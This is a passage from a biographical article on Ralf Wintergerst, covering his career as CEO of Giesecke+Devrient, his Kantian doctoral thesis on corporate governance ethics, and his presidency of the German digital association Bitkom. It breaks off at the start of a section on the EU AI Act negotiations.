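# Ralf Wintergerst: From Giesecke+Devrient to the Presidency of Bitkom

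## Career at Giesecke+Devrient

Ralf Wintergerst has been chief executive of Giesecke+Devrient (G+D), a security technology company in Munich, since November 2016. He has also been president of Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, since June 2023, and he takes part in the German debate on artificial intelligence (AI) in that role. He has spent almost all of his documented career at G+D.

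Hermann Giesecke and Alphonse Devrient founded Giesecke+Devrient in Leipzig in 1852 as a printer of banknotes and securities. Older documents spell the name Giesecke & Devrient. The company still prints banknotes, makes the paper and security features for them, and builds the machines central banks use to count and sort cash. It also produces payment cards, SIM cards and passports, writes software for banks, and supplies the German government with encryption through secunet, a listed subsidiary. The group had 14,561 employees at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025*.

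G+D itself is not listed on the stock market. The von Mitschke-Collande family owns it through the group's top holding company, MC Familiengesellschaft. According to Giesecke+Devrient's *G+D implements orderly generation change*, Verena von Mitschke-Collande passed her supervisory board seat to Marian von Mitschke-Collande, a member of the family's sixth generation.

German companies of G+D's size have two boards. The management board (Geschäftsführung) runs the business, and its chairman is the chief executive. The supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints and oversees the managers. The law gives employee representatives half the seats on the supervisory board if a company has more than 2,000 employees in Germany, which at G+D means six of twelve. In 2025 this board held three ordinary meetings on results, large investments, risks and takeovers. Between meetings, the managers sent it quarterly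 reports and kept in regular contact with its chairman, Klaus Josef Lutz.

### From smartcards to banknotes

Wintergerst joined G+D in 1998 as director of international subsidiaries in the cards business, according to secunet's *Dr Ralf Wintergerst*, the fullest of his official biographies. Giesecke+Devrient's *Curriculum Vitae* starts at the same point. Neither names an earlier employer, nor do the announcements of his later promotions. He was 53 in July 2016, so he must have been in his mid-thirties when he joined, and the record probably omits some years of his working life.

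He soon moved from cards to the banknote processing division, which sells counting and sorting machines and related services. He held several management posts there from 1999 to 2005 and became its head in 2006. He spent about seventeen of his first eighteen years at the company in the cash business.

Wintergerst joined G+D's management board in 2013, a bad year in which the company's profit fell by 90 percent, to 2.6 million euros. Walter Schlebusch had become chief executive that June and was temporarily running the Banknote unit himself. On 25 October the supervisory board gave the unit to Wintergerst, effective 1 December, and hired Stefan Auerbach from the IT company Wincor Nixdorf to run Mobile Security, the other large unit. Casino Enterprise Management published the company's announcement as *New Path for G&D's Management Board* (2013).

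The profit figure comes from Eurofound's *Giesecke & Devrient (G&D), Internal restructuring in Germany* (2014), a factsheet on the job cuts that followed. Eurofound, the EU agency that tracks large job cuts, based it on reports in three German newspapers. In December 2014 G+D announced that it would cut about 950 of its 4,000 jobs in Germany by the end of 2016. Munich was to lose 630 jobs outright and another 150 through relocation. Management blamed overcapacity in the market and heavy pressure on prices. The company closed its Munich banknote printing works in 2015 and moved the capacity to Leipzig, where it later planned to raise the workforce from 350 to 400 (Eurofound, 2016). Banknote printing was part of Wintergerst's unit, but the published accounts do not show how much of the plan was his and how much was Schlebusch's.

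By 2015 the company had recovered. Giesecke+Devrient's *Back on the Path to Success* (2016) reports that sales that year passed 2 billion euros for the first time, and that operating profit before restructuring costs rose by around 40 million euros to almost 102 million. Printed Electronics Now's *G&D Breaks Through 2 Billion Revenue Mark for the First Time* (2016) puts sales in Wintergerst's unit at 919.8 million euros, the highest of the three units. His unit also grew the slowest, by under 4 percent, compared with nearly 10 percent for the group.

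### The succession of 2016

On 21 July 2016 the supervisory board decided unanimously that Wintergerst would succeed Schlebusch on 1 November. Schlebusch, then 67, left because of his age and moved to the advisory board, a smaller body beside the supervisory board. Lutz explained the choice in the company's announcement, *Succession in the Management Board at Giesecke & Devrient decided* (2016), saying that Wintergerst had known every side of the business for many years and would continue on Schlebusch's path. The announcement also credited Wintergerst with work on product development, particularly software, and with helping to make the group more international. Its main message was that the restructuring had worked and the board wanted no change of course.

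The unanimous vote is better evidence of Wintergerst's standing than the announcement. Announcements of this kind praise the person chosen, and this one mentions a "careful selection process" without naming any other candidate. Half of the voters represented the staff, and they voted for a member of the management board that had announced the job cuts nineteen months earlier.

Wolfram Seidemann took over the Banknote unit. He was already designated in September 2016 to head a new "group division" for currency technology, according to Giesecke+Devrient's *Succession for the Banknote Business Unit at Giesecke & Devrient decided* (2016). The reorganisation, the first visible act of Wintergerst's term, had therefore begun under Schlebusch, while Wintergerst was on the board.

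### A group of separate companies

The new structure divided G+D into four companies: Currency Technology for the banknote business, Mobile Security for cards and SIMs, Veridos for identity documents, and secunet. Veridos is a joint venture in which the federal printer Bundesdruckerei holds 40 percent. The split applied internally from the start of 2017, and Giesecke+Devrient (2017) expected it to take legal effect in the third quarter. Wintergerst argued that the four companies would be "much closer to their markets" and could carry out customers' wishes faster, while the centre kept to strategic support. A fifth, small company, advance52, was to work with customers to develop digital products for payment, identity and connectivity, then hand them to the other companies to sell.

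On 30 November 2017, a year into Wintergerst's term, the company announced that it would close its plant in Nitra, Slovakia, which made payment cards, SIM cards and blank identity cards. The plant employed about 370 people, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Production of ID and bank cards in Nitra ends* (2017). The company offered them jobs at its other European plants or financial compensation. Eurofound's *Giesecke Devrient Mobile Security Slovakia, Closure in Slovakia* (2018) attributes the closure to growing competition in card production and says the redundancies began in April 2018. Lars Hoppe, head of Mobile Security, explained the decision to the Slovak press, which is how the new structure was meant to work.

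The group's results nonetheless improved from 2016 to 2017. Printed Electronics Now's *Giesecke+Devrient Increases Revenue and Earnings* (2018) reports that sales rose by more than 2 percent to 2.14 billion euros and net profit by 28 percent to 67 million euros.

Selling to states also carries political risk. Until 2021, G+D supplied Myanmar's state printer with raw materials and machine components for the national currency, the kyat. After the army seized power on 1 February that year, G+D first restricted the business and then stopped all deliveries, citing the violence between the military and the civilian population. Free Malaysia Today's *German firm cuts supply of Myanmar bank note components* (2021) reported the stop on 31 March.

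### Growth since 2016

The table compares the year Wintergerst took over with the two most recent full years. The figures come from the company and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Million euros | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | about 2,090 | 3,132.1 | 3,173.3 |
| Adjusted operating profit | 125 | 187.3 | 211.5 |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| Net profit | 52.5 | 88.3 | 85.3 |
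| Sales of the banknote business | 928 | 1,197.6 | 1,222.5 |

"Adjusted" figures exclude restructuring costs. Sales have grown by about half in nine years. Operating profit also rose by about half from 2016 to 2024, so the margin was 6.0 percent in both years. In 2025 it was 6.7 percent.

Giesecke+Devrient's sales first passed 3 billion euros in 2024, reaching more than 3.1 billion according to the company's *Jahresbericht 2024*. In May 2024 the company had announced that it reached the three-billion mark for the first time in 2023, but its annual report for that year gives sales of 2,973.3 million euros, 17.7 percent more than in 2022.

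Most of the growth came from outside the banknote business, which grew by about a third while the group grew by half. The clearest case is secunet, whose sales rose from around 115 million euros in 2016 to 394 million in 2023 as German authorities spent more on IT security. By 2023, Mobile Security's sales, at 1,187 million euros, had also overtaken Currency Technology's, at 1,075 million.

G+D now reports its business in three segments. Digital Security, which combines connectivity, identity documents and secunet's encryption, had sales of 1,160.6 million euros in 2025, up 7.9 percent. Currency Technology remained the largest segment. Sales in Financial Platforms, the payments and banking segment, fell 6.9 percent to 889.3 million euros. The opening pages of the 2025 annual report describe a strong year for all three segments alike, but its management report describes weak demand for payment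 cards, especially in Turkey and India, because many banks now let customers keep their cards longer. Exchange rates also hurt the segment. The company consolidated card production capacity at two sites and says this made the business more profitable.

Restructuring across the group cost 23.6 million euros in 2025, up from 17.2 million the year before, and net profit fell by 3.4 percent. The company attributes the fall mainly to a smaller tax benefit than in 2024. Orders, however, reached a record of about 3.6 billion euros. Wintergerst stressed this figure most in the report's interview because it indicates future sales.

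### Payments, identities and the digital euro

Wintergerst has used acquisitions to move the payments business from plastic cards towards software. In 2020 G+D bought 30 percent of Netcetera, a Zurich software company that works for banks, and by the end of 2025 it held 97.5 percent. Among other things, Netcetera manages payment tokens, numbers that replace the real card number in a phone wallet or an online shop so that a thief who steals a token cannot use it elsewhere. It now manages more than 1.4 billion of them, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *G+D verwaltet 1,4 Milliarden Payment-Token für Banken und Kartenherausgeber* (2026).

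G+D's most important acquisition in Germany is the payments and banking services business of Bank-Verlag, a subsidiary of the Association of German Banks. G+D signed the contract in 2025 and completed the deal in the first quarter of 2026. Wintergerst says one in four German card and internet payments runs over Bank-Verlag's systems. He expects smaller and medium-sized banks in particular to need a partner, because they have to modernise their systems and make them more secure while preparing for new ways of paying.

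G+D bought 81 percent of XTec, a Miami company, on 27 February 2026. The provisional price was 72 million dollars, plus another 10 million if certain conditions are met. XTec controls who can log in to sensitive computer systems at many US government agencies, so the takeover needed approval from the American authorities. Wintergerst called the approval a sign of trust in G+D. The takeover also gives G+D a role in the security systems of another state, while at home the company presents itself as a supplier of digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology a country depends on.

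The agreement with the European Central Bank (ECB) combines the old business with the new one. The digital euro is a planned electronic currency that the ECB would issue itself, as it does cash. Under the framework agreement, G+D and its partners Nexi, a payments company, and Capgemini, an IT consultancy, are to design and develop the components that have to work offline and integrate them into the wider system. Users would hold their balance on a smartcard or phone, and payments would pass directly from one device to another without an internet connection. No bank, payment provider or central bank could record the details, so payments would be almost as private as cash. G+D had been working on offline payments for some years with Filia, its own digital currency system for central banks. When the annual report appeared in spring 2026, the ECB had not issued a digital euro, and the report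 does not include the contract's value.

G+D earns money when public bodies and banks worry about the misuse of AI, and also when they adopt it. In the report's interview, Wintergerst called deepfakes and manipulated identities a growing challenge and one of many signs that demand for security technology is rising. In 2025 the company made a fake video of him as a karate competitor bound for the Olympic Games, to show staff how easy such material now is to produce. secunet has developed a platform with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chipmaker Nvidia on which authorities can run AI models without an internet connection. Netcetera sells software that uses machine learning to spot bots trying out series of card numbers.

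### The management board since May 2024

On 1 May 2024 the management board had three members for the first time. Wintergerst remained chief executive. Jan Thyen, who had been with G+D since 2010, succeeded Peter Zattler as finance chief, a post Zattler had held since 2001. Gabriel von Mitschke-Collande, a member of the sixth generation of the owner family, took the new post of chief digital officer. He had previously held the same title at BayWa, a Munich trading group.

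Their duties have since changed. Giesecke+Devrient's *G+D Management Team* lists Wintergerst as responsible for strategy, acquisitions, the venture capital arm, corporate security, the technology office, legal affairs, compliance and, as labour director, human resources. Von Mitschke-Collande has also led the Financial Platforms segment since September 2026, and he is responsible for the company's work on AI, including the internal organisation that runs its AI platform.

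## Education and the doctoral thesis on corporate ethics

Wintergerst studied business administration and holds two master's degrees, one in management and one in politics, philosophy and economics. He also has a doctorate from Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU) in Munich. His official German-language CV from Giesecke+Devrient gives no years for these degrees and names a university only for the doctorate. It lists the thesis subject as corporate governance and management, which suggests that the doctorate was in business.

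Wintergerst's doctorate is in philosophy. In *Ethik der Corporate Governance*, Wintergerst (2021) looked to the ethics of the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant for a better basis for the rules on running companies. He took the oral examination on 8 November 2021, five years after he became chief executive. The referees were Stephan Sellmaier and Wilhelm Vossenkuhl, an emeritus professor who had already supervised his master's thesis in politics, philosophy and economics. Wintergerst says his discussions with Vossenkuhl gave him the decisive push towards this subject. He also thanks colleagues at G+D, with whom he discussed his arguments and tried them out in practice.

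### Why he thinks more rules are not enough

In his thesis, Wintergerst asks what it means to run a company rightly and well while also making it successful. He starts from the diesel scandal in the German car industry, the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, and Bayer's purchase of Monsanto, which he counts among failed and overpriced takeovers. Legislators had been adding controls for decades. The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, and Germany introduced its first corporate governance code the same year, but serious failures continued. He concludes that governance also has to address the people who make the decisions, and that how they lead has received too little attention.

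He defines corporate governance as all the laws, rules and conditions within which managers may and can run a company. These determine who decides and who supervises inside the company, and they regulate its relations with the outside world, such as the capital market.

### Owners, managers and everyone else

In his view, most of today's governance rules rest on principal-agent theory. Its modern form goes back to a 1976 article by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. An owner (the principal) hires a manager (the agent), who soon knows more about the business than the owner and may exploit that. Before signing the contract, the manager can hide weaknesses or important information. Afterwards, the owner sees the results but not most of the work behind them, and cannot be sure of the manager's intentions. A supervisory board may struggle to tell whether the company did well because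 of its managers or in spite of them.

Supervising managers costs money, and so do the bonuses that align their interests with the owner's. Economists call the sum of these expenses and the losses that remain "agency costs". Agency theory treats governance as efficient when these costs are low. Audits, disclosure duties and clauses for reclaiming bonuses after false accounts all fit this view.

Wintergerst finds the theory too narrow. It largely leaves out managers who identify with their company and put their own interests second. It also treats managers as answerable only to the owners, although employees, customers and lenders have claims on them too. And it assumes that only the agent misbehaves. Investors can also harm a company, for example by suddenly withdrawing capital, so he proposes a code of conduct for investors, similar to the British Stewardship Code.

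Stewardship theory assumes the opposite, that managers want what the owners want and care about responsibility and reputation as well as money. Wintergerst takes from it the warning that very tight control can destroy this motivation. The relationship is stable if both sides expect trust, or if both expect control. A self-interested manager will exploit owners who trust him, and a loyal manager will stop being loyal if they police him closely. Wintergerst still doubts that trust alone can support a governance system, because honest managers make mistakes too. Asking for information is part of a supervisory board's job and does not signal distrust.

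He also accepts the main idea of stakeholder theory, that a company must consider everyone whose support it depends on, but he objects that the theory offers no way to rank their claims. He adopts the view of William Lazonick and Mary O'Sullivan, who study innovative companies, that boards should build up a company's skills and direct its investment as well as supervise.

### Successful, right and good

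In his thesis, Wintergerst rejects Milton Friedman's claim that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, and Alfred Rappaport's "shareholder value", which puts the owners' return first. He accepts that a company needs profit to survive and invest, and that profit is a sign that customers want what the company sells. But he argues that a company's supreme purpose should not be to make the highest possible profit and pay it all out.

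He sets out five criteria of success, on top of the usual measures such as sales and market share:

- the company plans for the long term;
- it uses its profits sensibly, including for investment in its future;
- it has a good reputation and keeps its customers;
- it balances the interests of the groups that depend on it;
- it works sustainably and serves a purpose beyond making money.

He defines a *successful* company as one that stays competitive over time, keeps changing and adds value to society. *Good* management involves the company's stakeholders, helps solve problems outside the company and treats people according to moral standards. *Right* management means asking two questions that he takes from the management writer Peter Drucker, whether the company is doing the right things and whether it is doing them efficiently. He applies both questions to the environment and the company's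 purpose as well as to its business.

These definitions overlap a good deal because success already includes a benefit to society, so part of the conflict between success and ethics disappears by definition. The conflict returns later in the thesis, where Wintergerst grants that destructive managers can also achieve strong market positions and good financial results. He leaves open whether investors, customers or a company's own boards should judge the worth of its business.

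### An example: moving a factory

Wintergerst gives the example of a company that considers moving a factory to a cheaper region. The move would cut labour costs and could raise the company's value, but it would also cause social tension in the country that loses the jobs. Political risk complicates the decision, and he points to the trade conflict between the United States and China since 2018, which has made investors look harder at companies' dependence on particular markets. He names no company, but he knew such decisions from G+D, which moved banknote printing to Leipzig and closed its Nitra plant.

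The theories lead to different answers. On Friedman's view, the company should move if the move is legal and raises profits. Principal-agent theory helps the owners check whether the managers are chasing a short-term bonus, but it does little to help the workers. Stakeholder theory considers the workers and the town but doesn't settle how much weight they should have.

The law does not settle the matter either. It regulates dismissals, and the German Corporate Governance Code commits both boards to consider shareholders, staff and other groups while securing the company's survival. Wintergerst argues that laws can only provide ground rules for conflicts like this one. Codes can recommend proven practices, but they cannot remove the dilemma. His five criteria help frame the decision by raising the questions of whether the savings would last, how the move would affect the company's reputation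 and how the company would use the money. But they do not rank the answers, so they share the weakness he finds in stakeholder theory.

Managers had even less guidance during the Covid-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, boards had to keep their companies in business while protecting their staff, and no company had a template for this.

### Law, voluntary codes and judgment

Wintergerst gives the basic role to the law, which applies to every company, penalises breaches and allows firms to plan. It also protects companies that follow the rules from those that don't. But the law governs conduct, and motives become relevant only once someone has broken it.

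He doubts regulation mainly because legislators usually react after the event, and by then the problem may have changed. He adds that no regulation can stop a manager who is determined to commit a crime, that each reform creates more administration, and that the growing body of rules restricts entrepreneurial freedom. He still calls a modern legal system centrally important and treats compliance with it as the minimum.

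Voluntary codes form the next layer. A government commission writes the German code for listed companies, which must explain any departure from its recommendations under a principle known as "comply or explain". Wintergerst thinks this principle works partly through personal honour, because people find it harder to abandon a standard they have publicly accepted. He considers the code weak on training. Supervisory board members need no licence or special proof of qualification, and he notes that poor qualifications currently have no consequences. Companies also join initiatives against problems such as corruption or child labour, where the pressure to comply comes from society.

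Managers have to use their own judgment for what remains. Gifts and invitations are a typical case for an international company. What counts as ordinary courtesy in one country may look like bribery in another, and managers have to respect local custom without breaking the law.

Digital technology makes the timing problem worse. Digital products can enter many markets at once, and product life cycles are getting shorter. His example is the music industry, where downloads and streaming became dominant within ten years. Companies often react too late to such changes, so he supports pay systems that reward managers for preparing for the future. He observes that supervisory boards are recruiting members with digital expertise and that the heads of IT and information security have moved into top management. He argues that tight financial control is a poor tool for innovation because nobody can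 plan new products exactly and some will fail.

He also describes how regulation and technology depend on each other. Companies need secure IT systems to comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, while closer networking exposes them to espionage and cybercrime. His section on technology covers digitisation in general but not AI.

### A binding ethics for managers

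If destructive managers can produce good results, results alone cannot show that a company has good leadership. Wintergerst therefore looks at whether managers achieve their aims, how they treat people, and how they use power. He finds that destructive leadership does best where a few people hold most of the power, controls are weak and targets are unrealistic, and that it also depends on employees who go along with it.

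Personal decency is not enough to prevent this. Drawing on the management researcher Linda Treviño and colleagues, he distinguishes a "moral person", who is honest and fair, from a "moral manager", who also talks openly about values, sets a visible example, and rewards or punishes conduct accordingly. A company needs the same person to be both.

He turns to Kant for the principles because Kant framed his ethics as general laws that hold for everyone. Wintergerst wants to apply them where power is unequal, as between a supervisory board and managers, or between managers and their staff. He draws on three parts of Kant's work:

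- The categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Wintergerst uses it to test company mission statements.
- The essay "What Is Enlightenment?" calls on people to have the courage to use their own understanding. For Wintergerst this means that board members must form their own opinions.
- "Perpetual Peace", on law and relations between states, supplies ideas for a company's constitution, meaning its basic internal order.

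Wintergerst proposes a binding leadership ethics as an integral part of corporate governance. Its main elements include obligation, human dignity, loyalty, openness about intentions, and guidelines for managers' own conduct and for their teams. He also relates it to the German code so that companies can use it alongside their existing rules.

Openness about intentions addresses a problem that principal-agent theory handles badly. In "Perpetual Peace", Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while its principle stays secret. A board would fail this test if it promised to keep a factory open while secretly planning to close it. It might pass if it gave its real reasons for the closure, although the workers would still lose their jobs.

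### The problem of free riders

The most serious objection is that some companies could adopt such an ethics for show, while others could ignore it and gain an advantage over competitors that bear its costs. Wintergerst raises this himself and recalls how long companies took to fight corruption seriously in the early 2000s. He answers that the ethics must be binding, with clear rules and consequences for those who break them.

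That answer creates a difficulty because Wintergerst, following Vossenkuhl, accepts that ethics can justify a rule but cannot by itself make people follow it. A leadership ethics therefore will not bind managers as a law does. Free riders will exploit it unless it carries penalties, but then it starts to resemble the controls he has already found insufficient. Kant would add that a manager who behaves well only from fear of punishment does what duty requires, but not for moral reasons.

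Wintergerst cites research suggesting that ethical leadership improves performance. If it always did, free riders would harm themselves and companies would need little enforcement. But he also notes that some managers are successful yet destructive, so companies cannot rely on this effect. He devotes a separate section to the limits of a leadership ethics.

The proposal is most convincing within a single company, where the supervisory board can make managers' conduct a condition of keeping their jobs. The board has no such power over competitors, so binding them to ethical rules as well would require legislation.

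## Election as Bitkom president and other posts

Wintergerst is president of Bitkom on a voluntary basis, alongside his job running G+D. Bitkom is a registered association in Berlin that represents the shared interests of digital companies to politicians, public authorities and the public, in Germany and in the EU. In its first transparency report, Bitkom (2025) counted 2,286 member companies at the end of 2024. More than 1,300 are medium-sized companies and about 750 are startups, and nearly all the big international technology companies are also members. The members employ over two million people in Germany and earn just over 200 billion euros there from digital technology.

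Foreign companies can join as full members if they have an office or a permanent business in Germany. Of the members, 82.7 percent have their headquarters in Germany, 8.1 percent in the rest of Europe, 6.3 percent in the United States and 0.4 percent in China. The American members include Microsoft and Google.

Membership fees made up 15.6 million euros of Bitkom's 18.3 million euros in income in 2024. The 100 members that pay the most, about 4 percent of the membership, contribute almost half of the fees, but every full member has one vote regardless of its size or fee.

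Bitkom spent between 5.15 and 5.16 million euros on lobbying in 2025 and used the equivalent of 24.32 full-time jobs for it, according to its latest entry in the Lobbyregister (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the public register of organisations that lobby the German parliament and government. It spent about 4.56 million euros in 2022 (Lobbyregister entry, March 2024) and about 4.98 million in 2024 (Lobbyregister entry, December 2025). Spending grew by about 13 percent in three years, without adjusting for inflation, while the number of full-time jobs fell slightly from 2024 to 2025.

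The latest entry also names 256 people who lobby for Bitkom. The association had only 106 employees when it published its transparency report, so many of the 256 must have other employers. Wintergerst and other company heads from Bitkom's executive committee are on the list. Together, the people listed were working on 222 planned laws and regulations, on subjects from school funding to 6G mobile networks.

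### How Bitkom chooses its president

Bitkom's members elect their president indirectly, in stages set out in its *Articles of Association* (2024). The general assembly elects a main board (Hauptvorstand) of up to 100 people, which can appoint as many as 40 more. The main board elects the executive committee (Präsidium), which has at most sixteen members. This committee elects the president and up to four vice-presidents.

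A Bitkom president serves for two years and may normally stand for re-election once. A third term is possible only in exceptional cases. The executive committee must allow it, and the main board must then approve it with three quarters of the votes cast. Wintergerst is in his second term, so he would normally leave in 2027. If both bodies agreed, he could stay until about 2029.

The statutes describe seats on the main board as "personal and honorary" and apply the same rule to the executive committee, including the president. The German word for honorary, *ehrenamtlich*, normally means unpaid apart from expenses. "Personal" means the office belongs to Wintergerst, not G+D. If G+D left Bitkom, or he moved to a company outside it, he would remain president unless the executive committee dismissed him. One of his predecessors, Thorsten Dirks, moved from Telefónica Germany to the airline group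 Lufthansa and decided not to stand again, as Bitkom announced when Achim Berg succeeded him in 2017.

Bernhard Rohleder, the managing director (Hauptgeschäftsführer), is Bitkom's full-time head. He and the other managers are employees who handle the daily business and look after the association's assets. They follow the instructions of the president and vice-presidents, and the executive committee appoints and dismisses them. Wintergerst's relationship to Rohleder therefore resembles that of a chairman to a chief executive.

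Both men speak for Bitkom in public. On 25 August 2026, one Bitkom statement (2026) carried Wintergerst's comments on a two-day meeting of the federal cabinet, and another (2026) quoted Rohleder, who was pleased that autonomous driving was finally coming to Germany. The president usually gives the press conferences and background briefings, which makes him the better-known voice on large political questions. Bitkom issued 301 press releases in 2024, far more than a part-time president could write, so its staff presumably draft much of what appears under his name.

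### From the committee to the presidency

Wintergerst joined Bitkom's executive committee on 4 June 2019, two and a half years after he became chief executive of G+D. He was one of seven new members, along with the heads of Microsoft Germany and the payment company RatePAY. Bitkom (2019) announced their election together with Berg's second term as president. According to Bitkom (2021), the main board gave Berg a third term on 26 October 2021. This was the last term he was allowed.

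At its annual conference in Berlin on 20 June 2023, Bitkom unanimously elected Wintergerst to succeed him. Bitkom (2023) did not mention another candidate or say who voted. If the rules were the same as in the 2024 statutes, the voters were the roughly sixteen members of the executive committee, not Bitkom's 2,200 member companies. Every presidential election from 2017 to 2025 was unanimous, so Bitkom's leaders evidently settle on a candidate before they vote. The result is therefore weak evidence of how strongly they preferred Wintergerst.

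Wintergerst said on the day of his election that Germany had to become faster in digital matters. He named four priorities:

- the digitisation of the state and its administration;
- the competitiveness of Germany and Europe;
- their digital sovereignty;
- security in cyberspace.

He also wanted the industry to talk to the wider public, argue for digitisation and help more people take part in it. AI was not among the priorities, although ChatGPT had come out seven months earlier.

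The interests of Bitkom's members differ widely, even within the committee elected with him. It included Microsoft Germany, the software company SAP, Deutsche Telekom and its competitors Vodafone and Telefónica, the German AI developer Aleph Alpha, the network supplier Nokia, the engineering group Bosch, the consultancy Accenture, and Flix, which runs long-distance coaches and trains. A rule that favoured European suppliers in government contracts could help Aleph Alpha and hurt Microsoft. Phone companies want low prices for the network equipment that Nokia sells. A president can speak for the whole industry on such questions only in fairly general terms.

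Large companies also hold most of the committee's seats, although about nine in ten Bitkom members are medium-sized companies or startups. The statutes require Bitkom to give special emphasis to these smaller members. In 2023 a few of them had seats on the committee, including the software company Communardo and the young payments company Billie.

Wintergerst won his second term on 24 June 2025, again unanimously. Germany had just set up its first separate ministry for digital affairs, and he called this a chance for a modern state, less bureaucracy, a more dynamic economy and more digital sovereignty. Bitkom (2025) lists three new committee members, from Vodafone, Schwarz Digits (the IT business of the retail group that owns Lidl) and Helsing (a defence company that develops military AI). Aleph Alpha no longer had a seat. Ulrich Dietz of the IT company GFT left at his own request after 22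 years, and Tanja Rückert of Bosch replaced him as vice-president. By June 2026, Thomas Saueressig of SAP had also become a vice-president, and Christina Raab of Accenture had taken over as treasurer.

### Other posts

Wintergerst's official biographies do not all list the same posts. Some differences are due to when the biographies were written, and others probably to what each publisher wants to stress. A speaker biography for Bitkom's AIDAQ conference, online in August 2025, names his posts at secunet and Netcetera but leaves out the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the umbrella body of German industry associations. Giesecke+Devrient's biography includes the BDI but leaves out Netcetera. The secunet biography has the longest list but also omits the BDI.

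BDI's *Presidential Board* lists Wintergerst as a vice-president for the 2023–2024 term and gives both G+D and Bitkom as his organisations. BDI's *Board of Directors* lists him as a vice-president again for the 2025–2026 term.

| Post | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-president of the BDI | BDI | 2025/2026 term |
| | Giesecke+Devrient | September 2026 |
| Chairman of the supervisory board, secunet | Giesecke+Devrient | September 2026 |
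| Chairman of the supervisory board, Veridos | secunet | March 2026 |
| President of the board of directors, Netcetera | secunet | March 2026 |
| Member of the advisory board, cyber defence institute of the Bundeswehr University Munich | secunet | March 2026 |
| Chairman of the advisory board, Alliance for Cyber Security | Bitkom | June 2023 |

Wintergerst holds his posts at secunet, Veridos and Netcetera as part of his work for G+D. Parent companies commonly place managers on their subsidiaries' boards, and G+D's finance chief, Jan Thyen, is deputy chairman at secunet. Wintergerst has been on secunet's board since May 2017 and also chairs its technology and innovation committee. Because secunet is listed, its board has to consider shareholders other than G+D.

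His other posts connect him with industry associations and the state. Bitkom belongs to the BDI and passes the membership cost on to its own members. The university in Munich trains officers of the German armed forces. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the government's IT security agency, set up the Alliance for Cyber Security. An older Bitkom profile of Wintergerst describes the Alliance as Germany's largest initiative of its kind. The biographies of 2025 and 2026 do not mention the Alliance, so he may have given up that post since 2023.

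### A supplier to the state as the industry's spokesman

The priorities Wintergerst named in 2023 are close to G+D's business. His company sells security technology to states, and Bitkom urges states to digitise their services, depend less on foreign technology and protect themselves better against attacks. In October 2026, a year after the federal government adopted its plan to modernise the administration, Bitkom (2026) quoted him as saying that people's trust in the state requires a modern, digital administration. He was speaking for Bitkom's members, but G+D also stands to gain if the government follows this advice.

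According to its transparency report, Bitkom's demands for 2024 included a long-term German strategy for digital identities, based on the EU's rules for electronic identification. Veridos, in which G+D and Bundesdruckerei are partners, works in this field. G+D also takes part in Bitkom's lobbying as an ordinary member. Bitkom's *Public Affairs* lists it among the active companies in the association's working group on political affairs, together with Google, SAP, Volkswagen and Bundesdruckerei.

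None of this shows that he has moved Bitkom's positions towards G+D. Berg was already calling for stronger digital sovereignty on the day Wintergerst joined the committee in 2019, and it is one of the aims in the association's statutes. Many other members would gain from the same policies. Showing his influence would require a position that Bitkom changed after 2023 in G+D's favour and against the wishes of other members, and there is no known example.

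Berg is a second link between the two organisations. He joined G+D's supervisory board and advisory board in September 2015 (Lamandé, 2015, *Prof. Klaus Josef Lutz is new Chairman of the Supervisory Board*), having run the services company Arvato until the middle of that year. He therefore held both seats before he became president of Bitkom in 2017 and before Wintergerst became chief executive of G+D. He still held both seats in September 2026.

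From 2019 to 2023, Wintergerst sat on Bitkom's executive committee under Berg, while Berg sat on the supervisory board of G+D, which Wintergerst led. The heads of large German companies often sit on one another's supervisory boards. There is no evidence that the connection influenced the 2023 election, and Wintergerst's double role does not seem to have drawn published criticism.

Under its present statutes, Bitkom could hardly find a president without business interests, because members of its main board must own, manage or supervise a member company, or help to lead a member association. This requirement makes sense because active executives know what a new law would cost and whether companies could comply with it, and ministers may take them more seriously than a professional lobbyist. Having executives on the board also keeps members, rather than staff, in control of the association.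 Because the office is honorary, the president does not depend on Bitkom for a living.

The other companies on the committee are a further check. Many of them also sell to public authorities, so they would have every reason to object if Wintergerst used the office to win business for G+D, and the voting rules give them a way to do so. Bitkom tries to agree its positions by consensus, but if members vote, a proposal fails when more than a third oppose it. If between 10 and 33 percent oppose it, Bitkom adopts it and mentions the minority view in a footnote. If fewer than 10 percent oppose it, Bitkom publishes only the majority view. The executive committee can make the final decision when members cannot agree.

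These checks work best when members' interests conflict. They do little when most members want the same thing, such as higher public spending on digital technology, because the taxpayers who would pay for it have no vote in Bitkom. Every industry association has this problem, and Bitkom would still have it if Wintergerst worked for a different company. The voting rules apply to Bitkom's positions, but a president has some freedom to choose which of them to stress in speeches and interviews, and one from a security company will naturally know most about security.

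Bitkom says it represents the common interests of the digital economy, not those of individual companies. It has conflict-of-interest rules, which its legal department monitors. As described in its transparency report, these rules apply to employees, who must report any potential conflict. The president is not an employee, and the report describes no similar duty for elected officeholders. Bitkom (2025) presented the report as the first of its kind from a large German business association and as going well beyond what the law requires. The report and the announcements of Wintergerst's election in 2023 and 2025 name his post at G+D, so readers can take his company's interests into account.

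## What he has said on AI as Bitkom president

Most of Wintergerst's political statements on AI concern the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in regulated products such as machinery. Providers of general-purpose models, the large models behind services like ChatGPT, have separate duties. Most other uses of AI face few or no new rules.

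None of this was law when he took office on 20 June 2023. The European Parliament had voted on its position six days earlier, and Parliament, the Commission and the member states still had to negotiate the final text in a trilogue. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026.

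### Berg's line and the negotiations of 2023

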